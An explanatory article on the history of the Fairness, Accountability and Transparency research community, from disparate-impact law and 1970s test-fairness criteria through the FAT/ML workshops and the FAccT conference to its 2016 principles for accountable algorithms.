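# The Fairness, Accountability and Transparency research community: its history, its principles and the spread of its definitions of fairness

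## What is the Fairness, Accountability and Transparency community, and what came before it?

The Fairness, Accountability and Transparency community is a network of researchers who study how automated decisions affect people, above all whether these decisions unjustifiably disadvantage some groups. It grew out of a one-day workshop in 2014 and now meets at a yearly conference of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). Its members include computer scientists, lawyers, social scientists, and practitioners who build, buy or inspect automated decision systems for companies, governments and campaign groups.

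To most of these researchers, fairness means that a system does not, without good reason, treat people worse because of who they are. They usually check this by comparing groups such as races or sexes. Accountability means that an identifiable person or organisation answers for a decision and has to correct it if it was wrong. Transparency means that outsiders, including the person affected, can find out how the decision was made.

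Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, describe a subject that produced few papers for years, going back at least to 2008, and then grew in about two years into a major subfield of machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs derive their rules from examples. They wrote after about fifty experts from universities, industry and government met in Philadelphia. They judged that the basic science was still in its infancy.

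### The vocabulary, in one loan decision

Suppose a bank decides who gets a loan using records of past borrowers' income, debts, addresses, years in the same job, and whether they repaid. It uses these records to train a classifier, a program that sorts new cases into categories, here "likely to default" and "likely to repay". The recorded outcome that the classifier learns to predict, in this case whether a borrower defaulted, is the training label. US law forbids lenders to count race or sex against an applicant, which makes these protected attributes. Even if the bank deletes race from the records, the classifier can still reproduce a racial pattern. Where people of different races live in different districts, an address can serve as a proxy for race because it carries much of the same information.

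The base rate of a group is the share of its members who have the outcome in question, here default. A false positive is an applicant whom the classifier marks as a future defaulter but who would have repaid. A false negative is an applicant whom it passes and who then defaults. False positives cost applicants their loans, and false negatives cost the bank money. Some invented figures:

| | Group A | Group B |
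|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would default (base rate) | 100 (10%) | 200 (20%) |
| Refused, but would have repaid (false positives) | 45 of 900 (5%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| Approved, but default (false negatives) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| Approved in all | 895 (89.5%) | 780 (78%) |

Part of the gap in approvals comes from the base rates. But among people who would have repaid, the bank turns away one in ten in group B and one in twenty in group A. Approval rates alone do not show this difference.

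A real bank could not complete this table, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Chouldechova and Roth count this among the common causes of unfairness, none of which requires ill will. Their example is bail, where the authorities learn whether a prisoner reoffends only if they release him or her. To learn more, they would have to make some decisions that look wrong at the time, and those experiments may harm one group more than another.

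Labels also cause problems. Courts want a bail tool to predict crime, but the available records are of arrests, and police arrest more people where they patrol more heavily. A classifier that fits these records well therefore reproduces the pattern of policing. Group size also matters, because a classifier with the fewest errors overall will fit the majority, which supplies most of the cases. Chouldechova and Roth imagine a majority whose pupils hire tutors for the SAT, a US college admission test, take it several times and report only their best score, while minority pupils do none of this. The same score then means different things in the two groups, and a single rule fitted to everyone will be more accurate for the majority.

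### Disparate treatment, disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

American employment lawyers compared groups decades before computer scientists did. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, in which an employer treats someone worse because of one of these attributes. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that is neutral on its face disproportionately excludes one group and the employer cannot justify it.

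The idea of disparate impact entered case law with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. The company required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both excluded black workers disproportionately, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court held that this did not matter, because Title VII also covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation".

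Congress wrote the doctrine into the statute in 1991, and a case now runs in three steps. The complainant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can then argue that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the defence succeeds, the complainant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller impact. A gap between groups therefore only begins the legal inquiry. A formula that only requires two rates to be equal has no counterpart to the employer's defence.

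In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the guidelines' four-fifths rule, the agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). *Select Issues*, the EEOC's 2023 advice to employers on hiring software, gives an example. Eighty white and forty black applicants take a personality test scored by an algorithm, and 48 of the white and 12 of the black applicants advance. The selection rates are 60% and 30%, so the ratio is 50%, which is below the 80% threshold.

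The EEOC called this "merely a rule of thumb". A smaller gap can still matter when an employer makes many selections, or when its reputation has already discouraged members of one group from applying. Courts often prefer a test of statistical significance. The rule also compares only selection rates and doesn't measure errors. The imaginary bank would pass, because its approval rates of 78% and 89.5% have a ratio of about 87%, even though it wrongly refuses creditworthy people in group B at twice the rate of those in group A.

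The rule's legal basis came into question in June 2026, when the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the US executive branch, called the Guidelines unconstitutional. Its *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues that holding employers liable for effects alone, whatever their likely intent, pushes them to make decisions based on race. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam on which white firefighters had done better than others. The city risked a disparate-impact claim if it kept the results, but the Supreme Court held that discarding them because of the candidates' race violated Title VII. On the Office's reading, an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose.

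The EEOC plans to rescind its interpretive guidelines. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) projects final action in November 2026, taking effect in January 2027, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. Rescission would remove the agency's official method for measuring and defending a gap, but disparate impact remains in the statute, and private plaintiffs can still invoke it.

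### The test-fairness debate, 1966 to 1976

The Civil Rights Act also led psychologists to study the fairness of tests. Employers and colleges relied on standardised tests, and critics asked whether these discriminated on grounds the Act had just outlawed. In *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018) reconstruct the decade of research that followed and find that it already contained much of today's mathematics of fairness. The two bodies of work are alike because the questions in a test correspond to the input features of a classifier, and a test score is usually a weighted sum of the answers, which is a simple linear model.

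T. Anne Cleary, who worked for the Educational Testing Service, gave the first quantitative definition of test bias. She fitted a single line for all students that predicted college grades from test scores. The test was biased against a group if the line consistently predicted lower grades than its members earned. Cleary checked the SAT against grades at three state-supported colleges, identifying black students from admissions data, class photographs and a list kept by the NAACP, a civil-rights organisation. She found little evidence of bias. Later, larger studies found that the SAT predicted higher grades for black students than they received.

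In 1966, Robert Guion wrote that discrimination in employment was unfair when individuals with equal probabilities of success in a job had unequal probabilities of getting it. He recognised that nobody can observe a probability of success; an employer sees only whether the people it hired succeeded.

Critics of Cleary's definition objected that it ignored how false positives and false negatives diverge when groups have different base rates. In this literature, a "positive" is a candidate whom the test marks as likely to succeed. In 1971 Robert Thorndike shifted the focus from the test itself to how it was used to select people. He proposed that the number of people selected, divided by the number who would succeed, should be the same in every group. If half of one group could do the job and a quarter of another could, an employer that selected half of the first group should select a quarter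 of the second, using different pass marks if necessary. Thorndike saw that this rule would always conflict with judging each person by predicted performance.

In the same year, Richard Darlington showed how much these ideas differed by restating them as correlations, which measure how closely two quantities go together. Each criterion fixes how strongly scores may correlate with group membership. In the table below, A is group membership, R is the test score and Y is later performance. The last column assumes correlations of 0.2 between group and performance, as in Darlington's graph, and 0.5 between score and performance.

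| Criterion | Required correlation of A with R | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cleary's | corr(A,Y) ÷ corr(R,Y) | 0.4 |
| Thorndike's | corr(A,Y) | 0.2 |
| Group has no link to score beyond performance | corr(A,Y) × corr(R,Y) | 0.1 |
| Group and score unrelated | 0 | 0 |

A test that satisfies one line fails the other three. The criteria of Cleary and Thorndike coincide only if the test predicts performance perfectly or the groups do not differ in performance. Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that Cleary's criterion, oddly, allows a test's scores to correlate more strongly with group membership the worse the test predicts performance. They add that Cleary's criterion translates exactly into correlations only when the data are normally distributed.

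More definitions of fairness followed. Nancy Cole proposed in 1973 that, among people who would succeed, the same share of every group should pass. Robert Linn described, but did not endorse, a requirement that the same share of those who pass should succeed in every group. In 1976 Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick considered requiring equal pass rates across groups both among people who would succeed and among people who would fail. Machine-learning researchers later published equivalent criteria under other names.

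Research on such definitions then almost stopped. Hutchinson and Mitchell blame the number of competing criteria and the lack of a clear reason to prefer one. Several participants had said that the choice depended on values, which statistics could not supply. Petersen and Novick wanted to drop group parity and weigh the social benefits of each policy directly. Cole wrote in 2001 that the results had been "ultimately disappointing". Test designers still regularly use one technique, in which they compare how people of equal ability from different groups answer each question and examine any question that one group answers correctly less often.

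The debate also affected policy. From 1981, the US employment service ranked each test-taker only against members of the same ethnic group, a practice known as race-norming. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 banned this practice, the most direct way of closing gaps between groups, while also holding employers responsible for unjustified gaps. The same tension arose again in *Ricci*, and anyone who adjusts a classifier by group will face it.

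### Bias as a problem of computing

In computer science, *Bias in Computer Systems*, published by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum in 1996, called a system biased if it discriminates systematically and unfairly against some people in favour of others. The paper distinguished three kinds of bias by origin. Preexisting bias comes from institutions, habits and attitudes that predate the software. Technical bias comes from the limits of the technology, as when airline reservation systems listed flights in an order that pushed some carriers off the first screen, where travel agents made most of their bookings. Emergent bias appears only in use, for instance when a bank applies a credit model designed for salaried workers to the self-employed. The scheme made unfairness a defect that engineers could look for, like unreliability, though it gave no measurements.

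In *Discrimination-aware Data Mining* (2008), Dino Pedreschi, Salvatore Ruggieri and Franco Turini proposed a test for discrimination in the rules that programs extract from records of past decisions. These rules have the form "if these conditions hold, the applicant is a bad risk", and a rule's confidence is the share of matching records for which it holds. The test divides the confidence of a rule that mentions a protected attribute, such as race, by the confidence of the same rule without it. In their illustration, 25% of applicants from New York City count as bad risks, but 75% of black applicants from the city do, so the ratio is 3. An analyst would flag any rule whose ratio exceeds a chosen limit. They also addressed proxies for protected attributes, by combining a rule about a neighbourhood with outside knowledge of who lives there.

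In *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (2013), Latanya Sweeney tested a working ad system from the outside. She searched for 2,184 personal names on Google and on the Reuters news site, which carried ads placed by Google. Some ads, from a firm selling public records, suggested that the person had been arrested. On the Reuters site, this wording appeared in 60% of the firm's ads for names given mostly to black babies and 48% of its ads for names given mostly to white babies, whether or not the firm had an arrest record under that name. Sweeney then applied the four-fifths test used for employment discrimination. Neutral ads made up 40% of the firm's ads for the black-associated names and 52% for the white-associated names, a ratio of 77%, which is below the test's 80% threshold. She could not establish the cause. The firm said it had provided the same ad texts for groups of last names,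 regardless of first name, so Google's system may have learned the pattern from which ads people clicked.

Sweeney's use of the four-fifths rule was a rare case of one field borrowing from another. Friedman and Nissenbaum had published in a journal of information systems, Pedreschi and his colleagues had presented at a data-mining conference, psychologists had written in journals of educational measurement, and lawyers had argued over disparate impact in courts and law reviews. Cole's 1973 criterion reappeared in machine learning in 2016, but Hutchinson and Mitchell did not set out the connection in detail until 2018. These researchers had no regular meeting where they would have come across one another's work until the workshop series began in 2014.

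## How did a one-day workshop in 2014 become an annual ACM conference?

Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas organised the first FAT/ML workshop, held in Montréal on 12 December 2014. It was a satellite of NIPS, a large annual machine learning conference now called NeurIPS. Such a workshop is easy to start because the host conference supplies the room and much of the audience, and the organisers don't have to commit to a second one.

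### Montréal, 2014

At the start of 2014, President Obama ordered a 90-day review of "big data", the large-scale collection and analysis of records about people. Hardt and Barocas built their workshop announcement, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* (NeurIPS), around the resulting White House report, *Big Data: Seizing Opportunities, Preserving Values*. The report concluded that big data could do harm beyond the loss of privacy. Decisions based on it might have discriminatory effects even if nobody meant to discriminate, which US employment law calls disparate impact. The report also raised the concern that people would face decisions from an "impenetrable set of algorithms". It recommended that the government acquire technical expertise to stop discrimination, and that researchers study how automated decisions come to encode it.

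Hardt and Barocas offered the workshop as a response. They presented fairness both as a constraint on the use of machine learning and as a source of new problems for computer scientists. These included how a classifier can be accurate without discriminating and which formal definitions of fairness are meaningful. They also asked whether a classifier can stay accurate once the public knows which signals it relies on and can try to game them, and whether there are practical ways to test an existing classifier against a policy.

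The mathematician Cathy O'Neil described the day on her blog, mathbabe, in *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014). When she left her job at Intent Media in 2011 to study these questions and write a book about them, she knew of nobody else working on them, though Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini had published their test for discriminatory rules in 2008. She was pleased that people from law, computer science and policy were now exchanging ideas in Montréal.

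Cancelled flights delayed O'Neil, who arrived in the middle of the third talk, by Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research. Wallach wanted social scientists to work alongside machine-learning specialists. O'Neil liked the idea but doubted that it would spread to finance, where she saw no tradition of employing social scientists. Wallach organised her talk around data, questions, models and findings, according to Microsoft Research's *Addressing Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*. On data, she argued that a very large collection contains many smaller ones, and that a pattern that holds on average may fail in some of them. Wallach later published a near transcript of the talk, Microsoft's *Big Data, Machine Learning, and the Social Sciences*.

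Michael Tschantz reported experiments that he and Anupam Datta had run on Google's advertising. They started browsers with no stored history, each representing an invented user, and recorded which ads each user received and what Google's ad profile listed about them. As O'Neil understood Google's privacy policy, it ruled out ads based on things like a user's health problems, but some of the invented users got ads of that kind anyway. In another comparison, invented men and women differed only in sex. The men got far more ads for jobs paying over $200,000, although the advertisers were really selling career coaching. As in Sweeney's earlier study of ads and names, outsiders could see the ads but not the reason for them. Google's system might have been responsible, or the advertisers might have decided that men would pay more for coaching. The same experiment might also turn out differently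 an hour later, because Google constantly updates its algorithm and advertising budgets change.

Sorelle Friedler presented work she had done with Carlos Scheidegger and Suresh Venkatasubramanian on removing disparate impact from data. Deleting race from a set of résumés leaves proxies such as postcodes, and the three had worked out a precise way to tell when the information about race is gone. They repaired the data by replacing each person's score with his or her rank within the group, so that a woman who outscores 90% of women counts the same as a man who outscores 90% of men. A mathematics department that wanted 40% women among its graduate students could rank the two sexes separately and take the best of each. O'Neil approvingly called this essentially affirmative action. The method is also very close to race-norming, which Congress had banned in 1991, so an American employer could not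 simply apply it to test scores.

After lunch, Ed Felten and Joshua Kroll described a system of encrypted records that would let an organisation prove it had applied the same algorithm to everyone. Lawyers call this procedural fairness. The system would expose an organisation that secretly applied different rules to some people, but an unjust rule would pass if the organisation applied it consistently.

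David Robinson and Harlan Yu, who attended the workshop, had worked with civil rights groups in Washington and contributed to the White House report that Hardt and Barocas cited. They talked about what policymakers understand of machine learning. The discussion ended with the conclusion that members of Congress respond to stories about innocent victims, so the researchers would have to find some.

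O'Neil sat on the closing panel. Foster Provost described a program that explains another program's decision by listing the inputs that most influenced it, such as the Facebook "likes" that led a model to predict a user was gay. Rayid Ghani was building a system to warn teachers which students might drop out, and asked how open such a system should be. The panel also argued about whether lenders should publish their credit-scoring models.

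### Four more workshops

Friedler, Kroll, Scheidegger, Venkatasubramanian and Wallach, who joined Hardt and Barocas as organisers of the second workshop, had all presented or co-written work in Montréal. The workshop took place in Lille on 11 July 2015, this time alongside the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Its call for papers, available in Podatkovje's *cfp. Workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* (2015), repeated the Montréal questions about accuracy without discrimination and about formal definitions of fairness, and added a practical dilemma. Researchers need to know people's race to check whether a classifier treats races differently, or to correct it, but laws and good sense restrict the collection of that information.

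The programme of ICML (2015) shows that the workshop now included researchers from the older field of discrimination in data mining. Salvatore Ruggieri, who had developed the 2008 test with two others, spoke about using methods from privacy research to discover discrimination. Sara Hajian, Toshihiro Kamishima and Kazuto Fukuchi spoke on related work. The other invited speaker, Nick Diakopoulos, studied how journalists can hold algorithms to account. Four groups then presented papers, all technical. Two described methods for training fair classifiers, and the other two examined how much accuracy a classifier loses when it has to be fair, one of them in predictive policing.

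The third workshop took place in New York on 18 November 2016. It shared a venue with the Data Transparency Lab's conference and the new Workshop on Data and Algorithmic Transparency (DAT), and was not hosted by a large machine-learning conference. Both of the other events focused on observing data-driven systems in use, as Tschantz and Datta had done with Google, so the organisers asked in FAT/ML's *Call for Papers* (2016) for work that connected theory to such studies. Their questions, grouped under fairness, accountability and transparency, had become more sceptical. They asked whether the law's definitions of fairness are sufficient, whether anyone can translate them into computational terms, and whether researchers could get beyond the four-fifths rule. They also asked "Who decides what counts as fair when fairness becomes a machine learning objective?" and whether it was dangerous to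 treat fairness as a computational problem at all. In the same year the community published its principles for people who build algorithms.

In August 2017 the workshop moved to Halifax, Nova Scotia, as part of KDD, which ACM's *KDD 2017 Showcases the Latest in Data Science and Machine Learning* (2017) describes as the largest and longest-running conference on data mining. Pedreschi and his colleagues had presented their test at KDD nine years earlier. The organisers of the first conference reused parts of the call for the Halifax workshop. *Taking Stock at FAccT* (Dudy, Simson and Long, 2026) traces the conference back to the workshops at NeurIPS, ICML and KDD but leaves out the one in New York, perhaps because it had no host conference.

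The fifth and last workshop returned to ICML, in Stockholm, on 14 and 15 July 2018. In their call, the organisers put special emphasis on causal inference, the study of what would change if somebody intervened (FAT/ML, 2018). Machine learning is normally used only to predict, and a model may correctly predict that a student will drop out without showing the school what would keep the student there. The organisers wanted recommendations aimed at causes, and definitions of discrimination that did more than require equal rates across groups. They also asked for work on how people collect biased data and how to correct it.

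By then there were similar workshops in other branches of computing. The FATREC *Workshop on Responsible Recommendation* (2017) was part of RecSys, the main conference on recommender systems, which suggest films, products or news. Its organisers sent newcomers to FAT/ML's reading list. FATWEB's *Workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency on the Web* covered web services. Language-processing researchers had a workshop called Ethics in NLP, and DAT continued the study of systems from outside. FATREC and FATWEB plainly took their names from FAT/ML. DAT and Ethics in NLP had names and concerns of their own, so although they were related to FAT/ML, there is less reason to think they grew out of it.

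### A conference of its own

A workshop paper brought its author little professional credit. FAT/ML accepted papers of four pages plus references and published no formal proceedings, so that authors could still publish the work elsewhere. Computer scientists, unlike most other academics, value papers in reviewed conference proceedings as highly as journal articles. A conference could therefore offer them a publication that counted professionally.

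The new conference could also recruit people who would never have gone to a machine-learning meeting. In 2017 the social scientist danah boyd, who was co-chairing the track for social science, law and policy, announced it on a mailing list for internet researchers and highlighted the option to submit a "non-archival" paper. Reviewers would judge such a paper like any other, but only its abstract would appear in the proceedings. Lawyers and sociologists publish in journals, and many journals refuse work that has already appeared in full, so without this option they would have had to choose between presenting their work at the conference and publishing it in their own field.

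The organisers called the conference FAT\*. Benthall explains in *Critical reflections on FAT\* 2018* that the asterisk, pronounced "star", is a wildcard, the symbol programmers use to stand for any text. It replaced the "ML" of FAT/ML, the "Rec" of FATREC and so on. In their first call for papers, the programme chairs acknowledged borrowing from the 2017 calls of FAT/ML, FATWEB and Ethics in NLP, and from those of two established conferences, one on internet measurement and one on cooperative work. Five of the six topic areas belonged to computing or measurement, and the sixth covered law, policy and social science.

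The conference met at New York University's law school on 23 and 24 February 2018. The organisers expected more than 450 people, according to the press release on FAccT's website, and streamed the talks. A committee of 46 researchers chose 17 papers. *Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency* (Friedler and Wilson, 2018) collects them as volume 81 of the Proceedings of Machine Learning Research. Two of the 17 are one-page abstracts, one on the legal right to an explanation and the other on the limits of automated analysis of social media.

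The programme deliberately mixed disciplines. Latanya Sweeney gave the first keynote, and Jason Schultz, a law professor, replied. Deborah Hellman, also a law professor, gave the second, on what makes discrimination wrong, and the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork replied. Some tutorials were explicitly meant to explain one field to people from another. In one, a public defender, a statistician and an entrepreneur explained pre-trial detention to computer scientists. In another, Arvind Narayanan took social scientists through 21 definitions of fairness and the politics behind them. Datta and Tschantz returned with a paper on discrimination in online advertising, written with two colleagues from Berkeley, including the lawyer Deirdre Mulligan. *Gender Shades*, a study of commercial face-analysis software, appeared in the session on computer vision and language and became the conference's best-known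 paper.

Two papers won best-paper prizes. One, by Aditya Menon and Robert Williamson, analyzed mathematically how much accuracy a classifier loses when it is made fair. The other, by Alexandra Chouldechova and three co-authors, studied a system that helps staff at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports to investigate.

Benthall, who attended, thought the conference was a success, but it also made him uneasy. Many speakers were turning ethical demands into mathematics, and the mathematicians had found that the various definitions of fairness conflict. He therefore thought that choosing between them was a political question, which computer science could not answer. He also noticed that few papers directly criticised the large technology companies, and that more dealt with the software of local governments. He saw the participants as well-intentioned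 people looking for technical fixes to economic and social problems. He repeated a suggestion by Michael Veale, who works on digital rights and regulation, that the conference add an "R" to its name for reflexivity, meaning that researchers examine their own position. Benthall preferred a "J" for justice.

### ACM, Barcelona and a new name

The conference began its affiliation with the ACM, the largest professional society in computing, at its second meeting, in Atlanta from 29 to 31 January 2019. The ACM became the publisher and added the papers to its Digital Library. The call by FAT* listed eight tracks, up from six. A new track covered empirical studies, including interviews and other qualitative work, and the law and policy track expanded to include "humanistic/critical analysis".

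The conference stayed self-governing. Under the by-laws published by FAccT (2020), an executive committee of seven to nine people runs it from year to year, and a larger steering committee votes on each year's general chairs together with the city they propose. The ACM is an "affiliate", a partner in putting on the event.

In the same month the two committees adopted a strategic plan, which FAccT (2019) has published. They wanted the conference to serve both computer scientists and people from the other disciplines that the subject needs. They also wanted a "big tent", with great variety in the systems, problems and approaches that researchers studied. The core topic was the social problems that come with computational decision-making, whether direct, as when a system denies somebody a loan, or very indirect, as when it spreads a demeaning picture of a group. Papers had to engage deeply with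 the social side of a problem that was realistic in the near term. The committees ruled out work on purely hypothetical problems, and the conference still excludes it.

The organisers redesigned the programme for the third conference, which was held in Barcelona from 27 to 30 January 2020 and was the first in Europe. Nearly 300 papers were under review. According to a FAT* announcement, the first two conferences had accepted a quarter of their submissions. If the 17 papers accepted in 2018 were a quarter, that year's committee had about 70 to read.

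The call for papers for FAT* 2020 in Barcelona listed five tracks: computer science, law, social sciences and humanities, practice and experience, and education. Law now had its own track, and specialists in each field reviewed that field's papers. Papers they liked then went to one more reviewer from a different track. Ganesh (2019), inviting internet researchers to submit in *Look out for the FAT*2020 CfP*, explained that the conference had been mainly about computer science and law and was responding to criticism from the social sciences and humanities. Critics had argued that fairness in systems made up of people and machines needs "more than just a computational tweak". She admitted that people in these fields might look at earlier papers and conclude that the conference was not for them.

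The other novelty was CRAFT (Critiquing and Rethinking Accountability, Fairness and Transparency), which the organisers modelled on a NeurIPS workshop that had criticised trends in machine learning. They invited panels, debates, art exhibits, site visits and almost anything else except ordinary academic papers, and people outside academia could submit proposals. In the FAT* call for proposals, they conceded that the field's success had drawn attention to the limits of what statistical systems can achieve. They hoped to bring together people "situated in different power structures" (quoted in AlgorithmWatch's *CRAFT*).

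Hongsup Shin, who had attended all three conferences, describes two CRAFT sessions in *Critiquing and rethinking at ACM FAT 2020* (Shin, 2020). One was about when researchers and companies should refuse to build a system, and the other was about disability. The disability session raised a difficulty for any method that compares groups. Disabilities vary enormously and many people do not disclose theirs, so an auditor may have neither a clear group nor enough data about it. Shin enjoyed both sessions but was less happy with the main programme, where each speaker had only eight minutes and some showed slides with many equations. Having a track for every discipline had brought the disciplines to the conference, but they still needed a way to understand each other's talks.

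Barcelona was also the last conference under the old name. The organisers had announced in Atlanta that they would change it, and a clause in the by-laws let the executive committee do so once without the usual vote. The process took a year and included suggestions from the community and a long check of the candidates. The new acronym, FAccT, takes two more letters from "accountability". The official reason for the change, according to the FAccT FAQ, is "to support greater inclusion". The website gives no further explanation, but the old acronym is also a common insult about people's bodies.

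The by-laws and the strategic plan both give the date of the name change from FAT* to FAccT as 25 January 2020, two days before the Barcelona conference opened. According to the FAccT website, the change came immediately after that conference. The committee probably amended its documents first and kept the old name in public until the event was over. The dblp bibliography lists the Barcelona proceedings as FAT* '20 and the following year's as FAccT '21.

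### From 2021 to 2027

The 2021 conference, planned for Toronto, took place online. By then FAccT had several related conferences. The AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), which also started in 2018, covers the ethics of artificial intelligence more generally. The Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing (FORC), which started in 2020, covers mathematical theory, including theorems about fairness. The ACM Conference on Equity and Access in Algorithms, Mechanisms, and Optimization (EAAMO) brings in economists who design markets and other rules for allocating resources. Its aim, according to its *Call for Proposals*, is to improve access to opportunity for underserved communities. EAAMO was in its sixth year in 2026.

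FAccT kept growing. In FAccT (2024), the programme chairs for 2025 said their main goal was to strengthen FAccT as a broad community. They described its subject as "responsible, safe, ethical, and trustworthy computing", which covers much more than decisions about loans or bail. In a CRAFT session at the 2025 conference in Athens, Dudy and colleagues asked participants to complete sentences about the conference, such as "FAccT should not…", and then put the resulting statements to an online vote. Six people wrote the first 33 statements. By the end of July, 128 people had voted, out of nearly 2,000 members of the community's main chat channel.

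The ninth conference, in June 2026, returned to Montréal, where the first workshop was held. Its chairs reported receiving 985 full papers, up from 812 in 2025, and accepting 325, or 33% (FAccT, 2026). Every author names a primary focus area, and the accepted papers divide by area as follows:

| Focus area | What it covers | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations and evaluation practices | Audits of systems and data; ways of measuring harm | 115 | 35% |
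| Experiences and interactions | How people use, perceive and suffer from systems | 78 | 24% |
| Power and practice | History, sociology and anthropology of computing | 40 | 12% |
| System development and deployment | Design and theory of algorithms and applications | 32 | 10% |
| Law and policy | Regulation, governance and legal doctrine | 30 | 9% |
| Normative foundations and implications | Moral and political philosophy | 30 | 9% |

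All four submitted papers presented at the Lille workshop would probably fall under system development and deployment, which accounted for one in ten FAccT papers by 2026. The small share shows how far FAccT has moved from the problem FAT/ML began with. It doesn't measure how much of this work researchers do, because they can also send a new fair classifier to a machine-learning conference.

In 2026 the chairs also introduced a second round of review, called revise and resubmit. Until then a paper had been accepted or rejected. Now reviewers could ask for changes, and authors had three and a half weeks to make them. After removing 52 papers that broke the submission rules, the chairs sent out 933 for review. They accepted 109 outright and returned 304 for revision. They later accepted 216 of the revised papers, which made up two-thirds of all those accepted.

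Most authors liked it, but some were angry that their papers were rejected after they had made every change the reviewers wanted. The chairs replied that the changes were necessary but not sufficient, since a revision can expose a weakness or make a paper less coherent. The number of reviewers, 640, had also not kept pace with submissions. Some reviewers spent time trying to work out whether a language model had written a paper, a problem that was new to the conference. The ACM's rules at the time let authors use such models to correct grammar, if they disclosed it, but not to write text. The chairs called policing this difficult and unpleasant, and asked their successors to find a systematic way of doing it.

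The next conference runs from 21 to 24 June 2027. FAccT's call for papers keeps the six focus areas and the revision stage, which now distinguishes major from minor revisions. The call also addresses some of the complaints of 2026. The deadline for papers, 3 November 2026, came more than two months earlier in the cycle, and authors will have five weeks over the New Year to revise. In principle, every author must sign up to review. The list of topics includes value alignment, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and "sociotechnical approaches to AI safety", but the chairs still exclude work on purely hypothetical concerns. Isabel Valera, one of the four chairs, co-wrote a paper on fair classification at the Lille workshop in 2015.

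## What did the FAT/ML principles ask of people who build algorithms?

Diakopoulos, Friedler, Arenas and colleagues (2016) wrote the community's *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms* for developers and product managers. The document is about 1,400 words long and has two parts. The first sets out five principles, and the second outlines a public statement in which developers explain how their system meets them.

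The thirteen authors drafted the principles at "Data, Responsibly", a seminar held from 17 to 22 July 2016 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science research meetings. The seminar's web page, Schloss Dagstuhl's *Data, Responsibly* (2016), lists all thirteen among the 39 participants. Barocas, Friedler and Venkatasubramanian also organised FAT/ML, which published the text on its website. Barocas worked for Microsoft and Cong Yu for Google, and the other eleven held university posts.

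The seminar's report, edited by Abiteboul, Miklau, Stoyanovich and colleagues (2016), lists the draft's seven principles in alphabetical order. By 17 November, the day before the New York workshop, the group had cut them to five by dropping privacy and human experimentation. It had also moved responsibility to the top and renamed "error and uncertainty" as accuracy. Diakopoulos and Friedler (2016) presented the five principles in *How to Hold Algorithms Accountable*, in MIT Technology Review. The wording on fairness stayed the same.

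The principles deliberately left out privacy and the ethics of research on people because other documents covered them well, but still encouraged developers to consider both. *Quality Criteria for Algorithmic Processes* (Rohde, 2018) identifies those documents as the OECD's privacy principles and the Belmont Report, a US statement of ethics for research on people.

### A person behind every decision

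Diakopoulos and colleagues start from the premise that people design algorithms and create the data that drive them, so a human is always ultimately responsible for a decision that an algorithm makes or informs. They do not accept "the algorithm did it" as an excuse, even when a program has learned its rules from examples. The principle also covers a bank whose loan officers sign every refusal but rely on a score, because the algorithm informs their decisions. The group uses "accountability" to mean a duty to report, explain or justify such decisions, and to reduce any harm they do.

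Under the principle of responsibility, developers must give outsiders a way to seek redress and must designate someone inside the organisation to fix problems promptly. Diakopoulos and Friedler explained that they did not mean legal responsibility. A company could comply by giving one member of its technical team the power and resources to change the system, and by publishing that person's contact details.

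Explainability requires developers to explain decisions, and the data behind them, in non-technical terms. For example, a defendant and their lawyer could challenge a mistake in a risk score if someone explained the score to them. Diakopoulos and Friedler did not accept that using a neural network, a kind of model that is hard to interpret, makes a meaningful explanation impossible.

Under the accuracy principle, developers must find, record and disclose the sources of error in the algorithm and its data, so that they can prepare for both the expected and the worst case. The group set no limit on how many errors an algorithm could make.

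Auditability means that interested outsiders can examine how a system behaves. They need documentation, terms of use that permit testing, and an API that lets their own programs submit cases and read the results. Tschantz and Datta had none of these when they tested Google with invented users. Diakopoulos and Friedler suggested that companies with secrets to protect use a private auditor, as in accounting.

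### The wording of the fairness principle

The fifth principle requires developers to ensure that their systems "do not create discriminatory or unjust impacts when comparing across different demographics", such as race and sex. Papers in several other fields later repeated this wording.

"Impacts" are what happens to people, so a developer can violate the principle without meaning to discriminate, much as an employer can under the doctrine of disparate impact. But a loan tool has several impacts, since it approves some people, refuses others and makes some mistakes. The group mentions unequal access, unequal results and unequal errors in the social impact statement, without ranking them. The imaginary bank described earlier passed the four-fifths rule despite its unequal errors, so whether it violates the principle depends on which figures one compares.

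The statement also leaves the choice of groups open. It lists eight characteristics: race, sex, gender identity, ability status, socio-economic status, education level, religion and country of origin. Some are protected attributes in US law, but an employer may have good reason to consider others, such as education. Developers are supposed to find out which characteristics matter by talking to people who know the social setting.

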